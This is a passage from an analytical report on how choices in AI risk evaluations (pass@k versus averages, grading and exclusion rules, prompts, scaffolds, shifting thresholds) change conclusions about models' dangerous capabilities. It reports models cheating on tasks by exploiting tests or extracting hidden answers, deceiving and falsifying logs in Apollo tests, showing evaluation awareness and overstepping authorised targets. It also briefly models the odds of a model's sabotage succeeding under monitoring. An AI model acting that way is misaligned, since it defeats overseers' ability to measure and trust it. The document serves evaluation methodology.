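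The published averages don't show where Claude models fall between these extremes, but they do set some limits. A model stays below the 2023 threshold only if all its successes, across ten tries at each task, come from at most 20 of the 42 tasks (22 of 45 for Claude Opus 4.6). The last column below shows how often the model would have to succeed on those 20 (or 22) tasks to reach its published average.

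| Model | Average tasks solved | Pass@1 | Success rate needed to stay below the 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.65 of 42 | 23% | at least 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% | at least 77% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% | at least 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47% | at least 97% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could plausibly have fallen on either side of the old threshold, and Anthropic's 20 runs were more than enough to calculate pass@10 and find out which. Claude Opus 4.6 very likely crossed the old threshold while remaining below the new one. It would have stayed below the old one only if it solved 22 tasks almost every time and never solved any of the other 23, which is hard to believe.

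In 2023, Anthropic argued against using the average. A developer runs these tests to find out what a model could do after some further effort, either by the company itself or by someone who has stolen the model. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten has the ability but lacks consistency, which is often easier to add. On this view, a 50% threshold is too high for a pass@1 score, and a developer that prefers pass@1 should lower the threshold.

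There is also a reasonable case for the average. Anthropic defined the capability as being able to do most of these tasks *reliably*, and a model that fails nine times out of ten is not reliable. The benchmark's unit tests decide which attempts succeeded, but an engineer would not have those tests and would have to find the one good solution among ten. An average also uses the result of every attempt, whereas a rule that requires only one success in ten counts a lucky fix the same as a task the model has mastered.

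The available evidence doesn't justify calling this outcome switching. The 2023 rule accompanied five placeholder tasks, such as building a simple self-spreading program and planting a backdoor in a language model. Anthropic warned that these tasks would almost certainly change, and SWE-bench was not among them. But in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card's entry for SWE-bench, Anthropic doesn't explain why its earlier reasoning no longer applied. The average suits the claim that a model can't reliably do a job, while the 2023 rule is better for an early warning that it may soon be able to. A developer that has made ten attempts can report both results without making any more.

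Anthropic kept the average in later cards, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The near miss in the Opus 4.6 card was therefore an average, while most of the other autonomy scores were maximums, the closest equivalent to pass@*k* for tasks with graded scores.

### The mix of measures across system cards

In spring 2025, the value of *k* varied by subject and by company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' methods and found pass@12 used for hacking challenges, consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions, pass@5 for a long virology task, and often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better AI).

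OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports pass@12 on more than 100 hacking challenges, with 16 attempts at each. The o3 model solved 89% of high-school-level challenges, 68% of college-level ones and 59% of professional-level ones. OpenAI described the measure as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt. If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, the figure is really pass@16, because the best 12 would include any success. A challenge that o3 solved once in 16 attempts would then score 100%, while the standard estimator gives 75%. This would overstate o3's ability, which is at least a cautious error in a risk report.

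Anthropic mostly used pass@30 for the hacking challenges it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's even where the challenges are similar. A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score 46% on pass@12 and 79% on pass@30. Anthropic reported that Claude solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. It disclosed beside these totals that they combined pass@30 results with pass@5 results from simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Allowing 30 attempts at the networks could only have raised the totals or left them unchanged.

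The value of *k* also affected which tests Anthropic ran next. Anthropic would move on to harder challenges if the model solved medium ones within 30 attempts in three categories, including attacks on networks and on remote servers, or if experts judged the model a significant advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no medium network or remote-server challenges, and Anthropic skipped the hardest tests. Pass@30 was much more cautious here than pass@1, but even 30 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of nearly 10% per attempt.

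A zero may also mean that the task is broken, which Anthropic says is usually the case when a leading model fails all 100 attempts. A low pass@*k* therefore supports a rule-out claim only if the developer has shown that the task can be done, for example by running a reference solution through the same grader.

In 2026, the choice of *k* mattered less for some hacking tests because models had become so good at them. Anthropic still used pass@30 for Claude Opus 4.6, but also reported its pass@1 on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. The model scored 100% with 30 attempts and 93% on pass@1, compared with 60% on pass@1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic no longer considered the test informative. The choice of measure can still change a conclusion when a model succeeds only some of the time.

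### Matching the measure to the threat

An attacker needs only one success if they can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, as when they search for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. The right measure is then pass@*k*, with *k* set by how many attempts the attacker can afford. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, which Anthropic considered roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours. A model with a 10% success rate would therefore cost about $10,000 per success. That is a poor deal for a company that could hire the expert for about $1,000, but it may be a very good one for a criminal group that can't hire one.

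Many attackers can't retry indefinitely. Suppose each attempt on a guarded system has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the attacker locked out. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has a 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, chance of success. Pass@30, which ignores lockouts, would be 79%. For a model trying to sabotage its developer's work under close monitoring, pass@1 may be a better estimate of its chance of success than pass@30, since the first failure could expose it.

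A novice who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may be unable to tell good advice from bad without weeks of laboratory work. Pass@*k* would overstate the danger in this case, because it counts a right answer among the *k* attempts even if the novice can't pick it out. Pass@1 represents a person who asks once, and consensus@*k* represents a person who asks many times and trusts the most common reply. Pass@*k* better fits an expert who can recognise the right answer. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for network attacks in its system card for Claude Opus 4, noting that success after many attempts may not help novices who need the model to do everything, but could still help experts.

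For accidents and misbehaviour, the event to count is a failure, and *k* is the number of times people will use the model. A model that behaves safely 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent uses without an incident. This probability is pass^*k* for safe behaviour, and it can be low even when the average is high. The average is still useful for estimating total harm when each failure does limited harm, but it is a poor guide when one failure could be catastrophic.

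The same problem affects tests of refusals. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, before the company added extra safeguards, responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests. If every request had the same 1.57% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who repeated a request 50 times would have a 55% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the model instead always answered a few requests and always refused the others, repeating a refused request would never get a harmful answer. Both cases give the same average, so a developer has to repeat individual requests to find out which is closer to the truth.

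Reliability matters most when the claim is that a model can replace a worker. A job that requires ten steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, will succeed only 35% of the time unless something catches the errors. Pass@1 on whole jobs, or pass^*k* on their parts, suits this claim better than pass@*k*. But some AI research work is easy to check. A company can time a program meant to train a model faster, so it could run a hundred attempts and keep the best. For such tasks, the maximum is the realistic measure, even though the threat is the automation of a job.

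Several of these situations apply to most models at once, so no single value of *k* suits a whole report. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic plotted the success rate on 30 Cybench challenges against the number of attempts. Readers can use the curve to find the success rate for the number of attempts they think an attacker would make, whether five or thirty.

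## Choosing grading rules, exclusions and task subsets

Pass@*k*, averages and consensus scores all start from a list of passes and failures. To produce that list, a developer must decide what counts as a pass, which attempts to leave out and which tasks belong in the test. One of these decisions can change a result greatly. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle software tasks that take a skilled person either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

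### Strict marking and partial credit

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% when Anthropic first ran it on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Someone looked for faults because a low score on this benchmark was bad news, but a low score might be welcome in a test of dangerous capabilities, and similar faults might then go unnoticed.

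Strict marking has its largest effect on questions with several parts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest version of a virology test, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. It would score 80% with partial credit, but only 33% (0.8^5) with strict marking. The strict score is still informative if the human experts used for comparison were marked under the same rule.

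Grading a continuous score as a success or failure also requires a cut-off. In the test of removing near-duplicate lines from a file, an attempt succeeded if it scored at least 80% on a measure of accuracy. A third of Claude Opus 4's attempts reached 80%, but the median score was 76.2%, so more than half would have succeeded with a cut-off of 75%.

Strict grading usually lowers apparent risk, but a trial that compares two groups can be an exception. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% average of people without it. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable but decided that this result was too close to that limit to rule out the risk.

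Every participant made at least one critical error, so if Deloitte had given no credit for plans with such errors, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no benefit from the model. But partial credit can also understate a benefit. If 15 of the points in each group's average came from easy steps that everyone got right, removing them would change the averages from 63 and 25 to 48 and 10, and raise the ratio between them from 2.5 to 4.8.

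Automated tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a small set of real software tasks on which an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Grading by manual review would give a lower score, which is the right one to use if the claim is that the model can replace an engineer.

### Language models as judges

No simple program can check whether advice is harmful or whether a model has lied, so developers often use another language model as a judge. They choose the model, its instructions and the cut-off at which a response counts as bad.

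Let *p* be the true rate of bad responses, *s* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are bad. Using a judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones gives a reported rate of 4.8%. Using one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.2% gives 1.4%. If people then check every flagged response, the rates become 1.9% and 1.2%. Checking removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the bad responses the judge missed, so it can only lower the reported rate.

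Developers can estimate these errors by testing the judge on examples with known answers. METR did this when it used GPT-5 to look for cheating by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The judge had caught 95% of the known cases of cheating by other models. It flagged 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 attempts, and people confirmed that 14 of those 27 were cheating. The 95% rate suggests that the judge missed about one other case.

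An automated judge's overall agreement with people is less useful when the behaviour being graded is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with the company's fact-checking model 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the fact-checking model tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. That level of agreement may be good enough to compare two models under the same judge, but a 25% disagreement rate leaves much doubt about any claim that a behaviour occurs 1% of the time.

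Raising the severity cut-off for what counts as a violation lowers apparent risk. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main, the faster model in GPT-5, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of prohibited sexual content. Its researchers read the responses and considered the violations to be of low severity. A grader that counted only severe violations might have shown no change. OpenAI reported both the worse score and the researchers' opinion, so readers could weigh both.

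The judge's instructions can also affect the results in less obvious ways. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't invent a verdict. The developer must then decide whether to count those cases as bad, count them as safe or leave them out, and counting them as safe gives the lowest rate of bad behavior. When a concept is vague, a developer can have the judge apply two definitions. In its tests of GPT-5 for deception, Apollo Research had its judge apply both a broad and a strict definition of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model suspects it is being tested.

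A new judge or marking scheme makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. After Deloitte updated its marking scheme for the bioweapons trial, Anthropic also reported a result of 1.53 times for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the updated scheme.

### Three ways to count a refusal

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and apparently gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer model scores slightly lower than the older one if non-answers count as failures, but much higher (46% to 24%) if they are excluded.

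The same arithmetic that applies to SimpleQA, whose questions are harmless, applies to a biology test in which a model refuses half the questions. Counting refusals as failures gives the lowest score and so the lowest apparent risk. Excluding them is better but can still bias the score, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

A developer can reasonably count a refusal as a success when testing safeguards, but shouldn't count the same refusal as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Someone who gets around the safeguards, or steals the model and retrains it, may still get the answer.

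Developers usually deal with refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the safeguards. Anthropic used one for part of a virology task that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused. But removing refusals can change other things about a model. On another virology task, the final versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, so a developer that wants the highest score needs to test both.

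### Crashes and cheating

Some attempts fail because a server crashes or a program runs out of memory. Counting them as failures makes the model look less capable. Dropping them makes it look more capable if the crashes mostly affect long, difficult tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier on average. Rerunning the affected attempts avoids both problems, provided the team does so whether or not it likes the score. METR learned that a bug might have affected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and that METR should ideally repeat its tests, and it collected its main results after that.

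Cheating is harder to handle. METR defines it as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

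| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 2.7 hours | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | not given | about 71 hours |
| Count as success | about 3.8 hours | over 270 hours |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 14 of 385 attempts made a difference of more than a third. A few attempts can matter this much because few tasks are near the limit of a model's ability. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in METR's test set that take one to four hours, the range of the best models' time horizons in 2025.

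The rule also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. The lowest figure puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, so the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure gives a low estimate of honest ability and counting it as a success gives a high one. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

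OpenAI published METR's estimate of about 2 hours 15 minutes for the original GPT-5, without a second figure that counts cheating as success. The second figure would have been useful because METR had found many cases of cheating by that model.

Marking an attempt as cheating lowers the model's capability score but raises its misbehaviour rate, so a developer should use the same list of cheating attempts to calculate both.

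### Tasks that nobody could pass

Counting impossible tasks as failures makes a model look less risky. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, and warned that such flaws can distort the case for a model's safety.

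A few broken tasks could have changed the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, just short of the 50% threshold. If three of the tasks were impossible, it solved 50.6% of the rest.

Audits that look only at failures have the opposite bias, since they can only raise the score. METR removed seven faulty tasks after reviewing failed attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" and kept the lower figure as its main result. When METR also counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which it still considered far from concerning.

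Repairing tasks is better than removing them because the test keeps its coverage. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in its benchmark of work in a computer terminal. After the changes, each task had been solved by at least one of the tested models. According to Snorkel AI, the largest improvement among 14 combinations of model and agent was 12.1 percentage points.

### Testing on part of a benchmark

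A subset can suit a claim better than the full benchmark does. For example, to test whether Claude Opus 4 could do long software tasks, Anthropic used only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that people estimated would take more than an hour. Including hundreds of short tasks would have raised the score without providing much evidence about long ones. But a low score on the hard subset supports only a claim about hard tasks, and a developer that switches from the full benchmark to such a subset will get a lower score from the same model.

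Cost and equipment are also legitimate reasons to use only some of a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 10 of the 20 research papers in PaperBench, those that needed less than 10 gigabytes of external data. On MLE-bench, it plotted results for 30 of the 75 competitions, which it described as the most interesting and diverse of those below certain limits on size and running time. Which competitions are most interesting is a matter of judgment, so outsiders can't check that choice the way they can check a size limit.

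Leaving out a few tasks can change a model's average score considerably when a benchmark is small. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, has seven tasks, and a score of 1 on a task matches an expert's solution. If a model scores 1.2 on two tasks and 0.4 on the other five, its average is 0.63. Leaving out its two best tasks lowers the average to 0.40, while leaving out two of the others raises it to 0.72. The Future of Life Institute lists RE-Bench as the only test that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research ability, so omitting tasks could have affected the whole assessment of that ability.

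Developers also use multiple-choice questions as a substitute for open-ended work. The questions are easy to mark, and models usually score higher on them because they can guess or eliminate options. A low score is therefore some evidence against a capability, but a high score is easy to dismiss by arguing that choosing an answer isn't the same as doing the work. Developers may also run these tests without help that a real user would have. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 no search or bioinformatics tools for its multiple-choice biology questions from LAB-Bench.

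### Averages that hide a high category

The invented results below come from a hacking test with 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%.

| Category | Easier tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 8 of 15 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Codebreaking | 7 of 15 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Networks | 6 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Analysing programs | 15 of 15 | 6 of 10 | 21 of 25 (84%) |
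| All categories | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The overall score of 44% suggests that the model is approaching the threshold, while the hard-subset score of 20% suggests that it is far below it. The worst-category score of 84% shows that the model is already well above the threshold in one kind of hacking, and the other three kinds don't matter to an attacker who needs only that one.

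Taking the highest category score produces some false alarms. If the model's true pass rate were 44% in all four categories, the highest of the four scores would still average about 54%, but chance can't plausibly explain a score of 84%.

The threat determines whether a model's highest or lowest category score matters. Anthropic set its LAB-Bench threshold at human-level performance on all four types of question. Claude Opus 4 reached or exceeded that level on three but was well below it at interpreting figures, so it did not meet the threshold. Requiring all four makes sense if an attacker needs the model for every skill, but is less convincing if the attacker can read the figures without help.

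An average rate of misbehaviour can also hide conditions under which a model misbehaves more often. Apollo Research found that GPT-5's main reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of attempts across 26 tests. In one test of whether it would falsify logs, the rate was 3.4% when the model had an ordinary goal and 20.7% when the instructions made that goal its only measure of success. Apollo designed these tests to provoke deception, so the figures don't predict the rate in normal use, but the 20.7% rate identifies a condition under which the model is much less reliable.

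### Telling a sound rule from a selective one

Most exclusions and subsets have a defensible reason. Readers can distinguish them from selective choices by asking whether the developer set the rule without knowing the results and applied it in the same way to every model.

Applying the same rules to every model keeps comparisons between models fair, but it can still distort comparisons with a fixed threshold. When METR removed the same seven tasks for GPT-5, GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%. The relative gap between the two models stayed the same, but both moved closer to any fixed limit. Terminal-Bench likewise removes tasks that all the latest models solve in all five attempts. This is fair on a leaderboard, but it lowers every model's score, so a developer using the benchmark for a risk threshold would have to adjust the threshold too.

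Setting the grading rule in advance protects the comparison with a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. METR was already counting cheating as failure by default when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still didn't trust the resulting estimate.

Some faults are found only when people read the transcripts. A developer can then ask reviewers who don't know the model or the score to check both passes and failures. For example, in a set of computational biology tasks, Claude models got some very high scores by finding answers in the literature or recalling them from training. Anthropic discounted these results because it was concerned about work on new pathogens, for which no published answer would exist. This is a good reason, but Anthropic noticed the problem during the runs and didn't say how many high scores it affected. Publishing the scores with and without those attempts would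 have shown how much the decision changed the results.

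## Choosing prompts, tools and compute budgets

A model's answers depend on how the developer sets up the test. The developer writes the prompt, builds the scaffold, picks the tools, limits the time or tokens, and decides whether to test the model with or without its safety training. In some published tests, these settings have affected the results more than the difference between one model and the next.

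### How the settings change a score

A model can fail because the prompt left out something it needed, such as the answer format the grader requires. It can also fail because the scaffold discards the model's notes from earlier steps, or because the model has no way to run the code it writes. A token limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded later. If a model can solve 60% of tasks but half of its solutions need more than a million tokens, a million-token limit lowers its score to 30%.

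More compute doesn't always raise scores. When Anthropic varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think about four sets of biology questions, longer thinking improved its scores on only one.

Anthropic tested both the released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a helpful-only version to check that safety training wasn't lowering the model's hacking scores. In tests of behaviour, safeguards can make a model look better. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported on a test of whether models overstep their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say in that comparison whether Astra had its safeguards on. If it did, they may account for some of the improvement.

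### Thousands of versions of one experiment

Vaccaro's simulation tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift toward an unrelated number seen just before. It covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts (one asking for human-like answers, one offering an incentive and one blank), three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each combination, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.

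This range is probably wider than a careful study would produce. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether the effect is real. Some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others, and some questions may provoke it more. Most studies would also average over several questions, which removes many of the extremes. Even then, there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine models, and a researcher could present a favourable three as evidence that the effect holds across models.

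Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, varied only the prompt. They studied embedding models, which take a text with a short instruction and turn the text into a list of numbers so that computers can search or sort it by meaning. They had three language models each write 15 instructions per task for 11 tasks, then removed near-duplicates, leaving about 40 per task. They ran six embedding models with every instruction and compared the results with the scores on a public leaderboard, which uses one instruction per task.

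For most models, the leaderboard scores tended to be above the median across all the instructions. Developers may have published whichever prompt worked best during development, but they may also have trained their models with the default instruction, so the pattern doesn't prove selection. Some defaults were clearly bad. Three models used an instruction about searching for passages even for classifying the sentiment of tweets, and their published scores on that task were near the bottom of the range.

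Prompt wording usually had a modest effect. The standard deviation of scores across prompts was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, though it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. On a test of classifying product reviews, one model scored 0.958 with its best prompt and 0.808 with its worst, which didn't list the possible categories.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that one model rose from fifth place to third when it was run with its best prompts and the others with their defaults. That gain looks fragile, because the model's average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9 when they resampled the tasks and prompts. Every model could reach or approach first place, but only if the others were run with their worst prompts. The study covered small models and English text, so its percentages may not apply to the much larger models in risk reports.

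### One model, two scores

Frontier models can still be very sensitive to the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. In the official setup, the model could see its past moves and brief notes, but the scaffold discarded its private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

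ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
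| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the adapted setup, the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the best of six scores, but the worst is 96.7%, so the choice of effort level made little difference. In the standard setup, the same choice could move the score by 45 points, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With a spending limit of $20,000, four of the six adapted runs would have finished, but none of the standard runs would have. If this had been a dangerous-capability test with a 50% threshold, three of the twelve results would have been below it.

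The setup also affects how much progress a reader sees. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures from November 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Compared with GPT-6 Astra's best scores, the newer model gained nearly 8 points in the standard setup and 0.1 points in the adapted one, where the older model was already close to 100%.

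The standard and adapted setups both give correct scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize says the standard setup keeps comparisons between models fair by leaving out company-specific settings. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, because the adapted setup shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A risk report usually needs the adapted score, because people who misuse a model can use those features too.

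### Thirty points between two testers

A similar gap appeared in a test that a developer did use to judge risk. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified version of four of the seven RE-Bench tasks, where an expert's solution scores 100%. The model averaged 24%, and its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. METR had earlier reported 51% for that predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed, but it didn't give METR's figure or explain the differences.

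The gap between the two testers' scores was about ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Weaker elicitation may not explain all of it, since Anthropic had modified the tasks and the two organisations may have combined repeated attempts differently. But if weaker elicitation explains most of the gap, Anthropic's 24% is a poor guide to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. METR's 51% would have left a much smaller margin for Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not automate an entry-level researcher's work. It would not by itself have overturned that conclusion, because 51% is still far below an expert's score.

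Anthropic described a real effort at elicitation in these tests. Its staff studied failures and rewrote prompts in response, included examples of how to use the tools, and tried techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. But readers can't judge from a list of techniques how well they worked. A better check is to run the same setup on an older model that others have already tested. If the older model scores far lower than it did in those tests, the setup is probably weak, and the new model's score is probably too low.

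### Weak setups and selected ones

The best-known example of a weak setup is from 2024, when Meta tested language models on CyberSecEval 2, its set of hacking tests. Meta concluded from the low scores that the models, in their current state, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Outside researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version, CyberSecEval 3, Meta acknowledged the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

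Nothing about this case suggests that Meta had tried a stronger setup and hidden the result. But a developer that ran ten setups and published only the lowest score could also have reported 5%, and readers could not have told the two cases apart from the score. Publishing every result would expose the selection, but it would do little about a weak setup if the developer ran only that one. Committing to a setup in advance has the same limit, because a developer can commit to a weak one. Only more work on elicitation can improve a weak setup.

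Selection can also happen gradually, as a team rewrites a prompt until it likes the answer. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call this PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"). They were writing about researchers who use language models to analyse data, but a developer can do the same when testing a model.

The two problems overlap when the effort a developer puts into a test depends on the score. OpenAI looked into ARC-AGI-3 because it found GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. It then turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT. Readers of a system card can look for uneven effort by comparing the tools and budgets used in tests that advertise a model with those used in tests of dangerous capabilities. If the dangerous-capability tests have the weaker setup, the developer should explain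 why.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to limit a model's tools during testing. Google DeepMind, for example, denied Gemini 2.5 Pro internet access during hacking challenges for security reasons. But the result only measures how the model performs without internet access, and a criminal might well use the model with it.

### When the highest score is the right one

Let θ_*i* be a model's true success rate under setting *i*. A rule-out claim concerns the largest θ_*i*, because someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the setting that works best. Typical behaviour is an average, Σ *w_i*θ_*i*, where *w_i* is the share of real use under setting *i*. The invented figures below show how far the two can differ for a rate of misbehaviour.

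| Setting | Share of use | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 70% | 0.2% |
| Chat with web search | 20% | 0.5% |
| Supervised coding | 9% | 1% |
| Long tasks without supervision | 1% | 8% |

The typical rate is 0.41%, and the highest is about twenty times that. A developer that tested only ordinary chat would report 0.2%, and one that took a simple average of the four rows would report 2.4%. The highest rate greatly overstates how often the model misbehaves in normal use, but the setting where it occurs is the one that most needs attention. If unsupervised tasks grew to 10% of use, replacing the same amount of ordinary chat, the overall rate would rise to 1.1% even though the model hadn't changed.

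The highest score is also partly luck, like the best of several runs, so it tends to overstate what the model can do. In a rule-out claim, that error is on the safe side. A developer that wants an accurate estimate of its best setup's performance should choose the setup on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

The highest score reflects only the settings that were tried, and the best of ten poor scaffolds may still score low. To support a rule-out claim, a developer needs to list the setups it tried with their scores and budgets, name any obvious ones it left out, and say whether safety training could have lowered the model's scores. It should also show whether the score had stopped rising. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra was still improving at the highest level of effort, so its score of 62.7% may not be its limit even with that scaffold.

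If developers correct the score of their best setup, they should recheck the other setups too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported its highest single-agent score on BrowseComp, a web-research test. It later lowered that score from 74.72% to 74.01% after improving its detection of cheating, and disclosed that it had rechecked only that configuration. The change is small, but readers can't tell whether that configuration is still the best.

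To estimate typical behaviour, the developer should test the version it releases, with the safeguards users will encounter, and explain how it chose and weighted the settings. It should also give the result for each setting, so that readers who expect a different pattern of use can recalculate the average. If the developer has little idea before release what that pattern will be, it can report the range of results, for instance as a specification curve, which plots the result under every reasonable combination of choices.

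## Changing thresholds and tests after seeing results

A developer can also keep a model's score but change how it interprets it. In risk reports, outcome switching usually happens in steps. The developer names a test as important and sets a score below which it will rule out a capability. A new model then reaches or nearly reaches that score, and the developer bases its conclusion on something else, such as a harder test, a higher threshold or expert opinion.

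It is reasonable to look for more evidence when a model scores above a rule-out threshold, because the score doesn't prove that the model has the capability. But if the developer runs another test only after an unwelcome result, there is a second chance to wrongly rule out the capability. Suppose the first test misses a capable model 10% of the time and the fallback misses it 30% of the time. If passing either test is enough to rule out the capability, and the misses are independent, the whole procedure misses a capable model 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of the time.

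Readers also need to know about the first test to interpret the second. Suppose a model without the capability exceeds the first threshold 30% of the time and always gets a reassuring result on the fallback test. It will produce this pair of results 30% of the time, and a capable model will produce the same pair 27% of the time, so the pair is almost no evidence either way. Someone who began by giving the capability a 30% chance should end at about 28%, but a reader who sees only the fallback result will calculate 11%.

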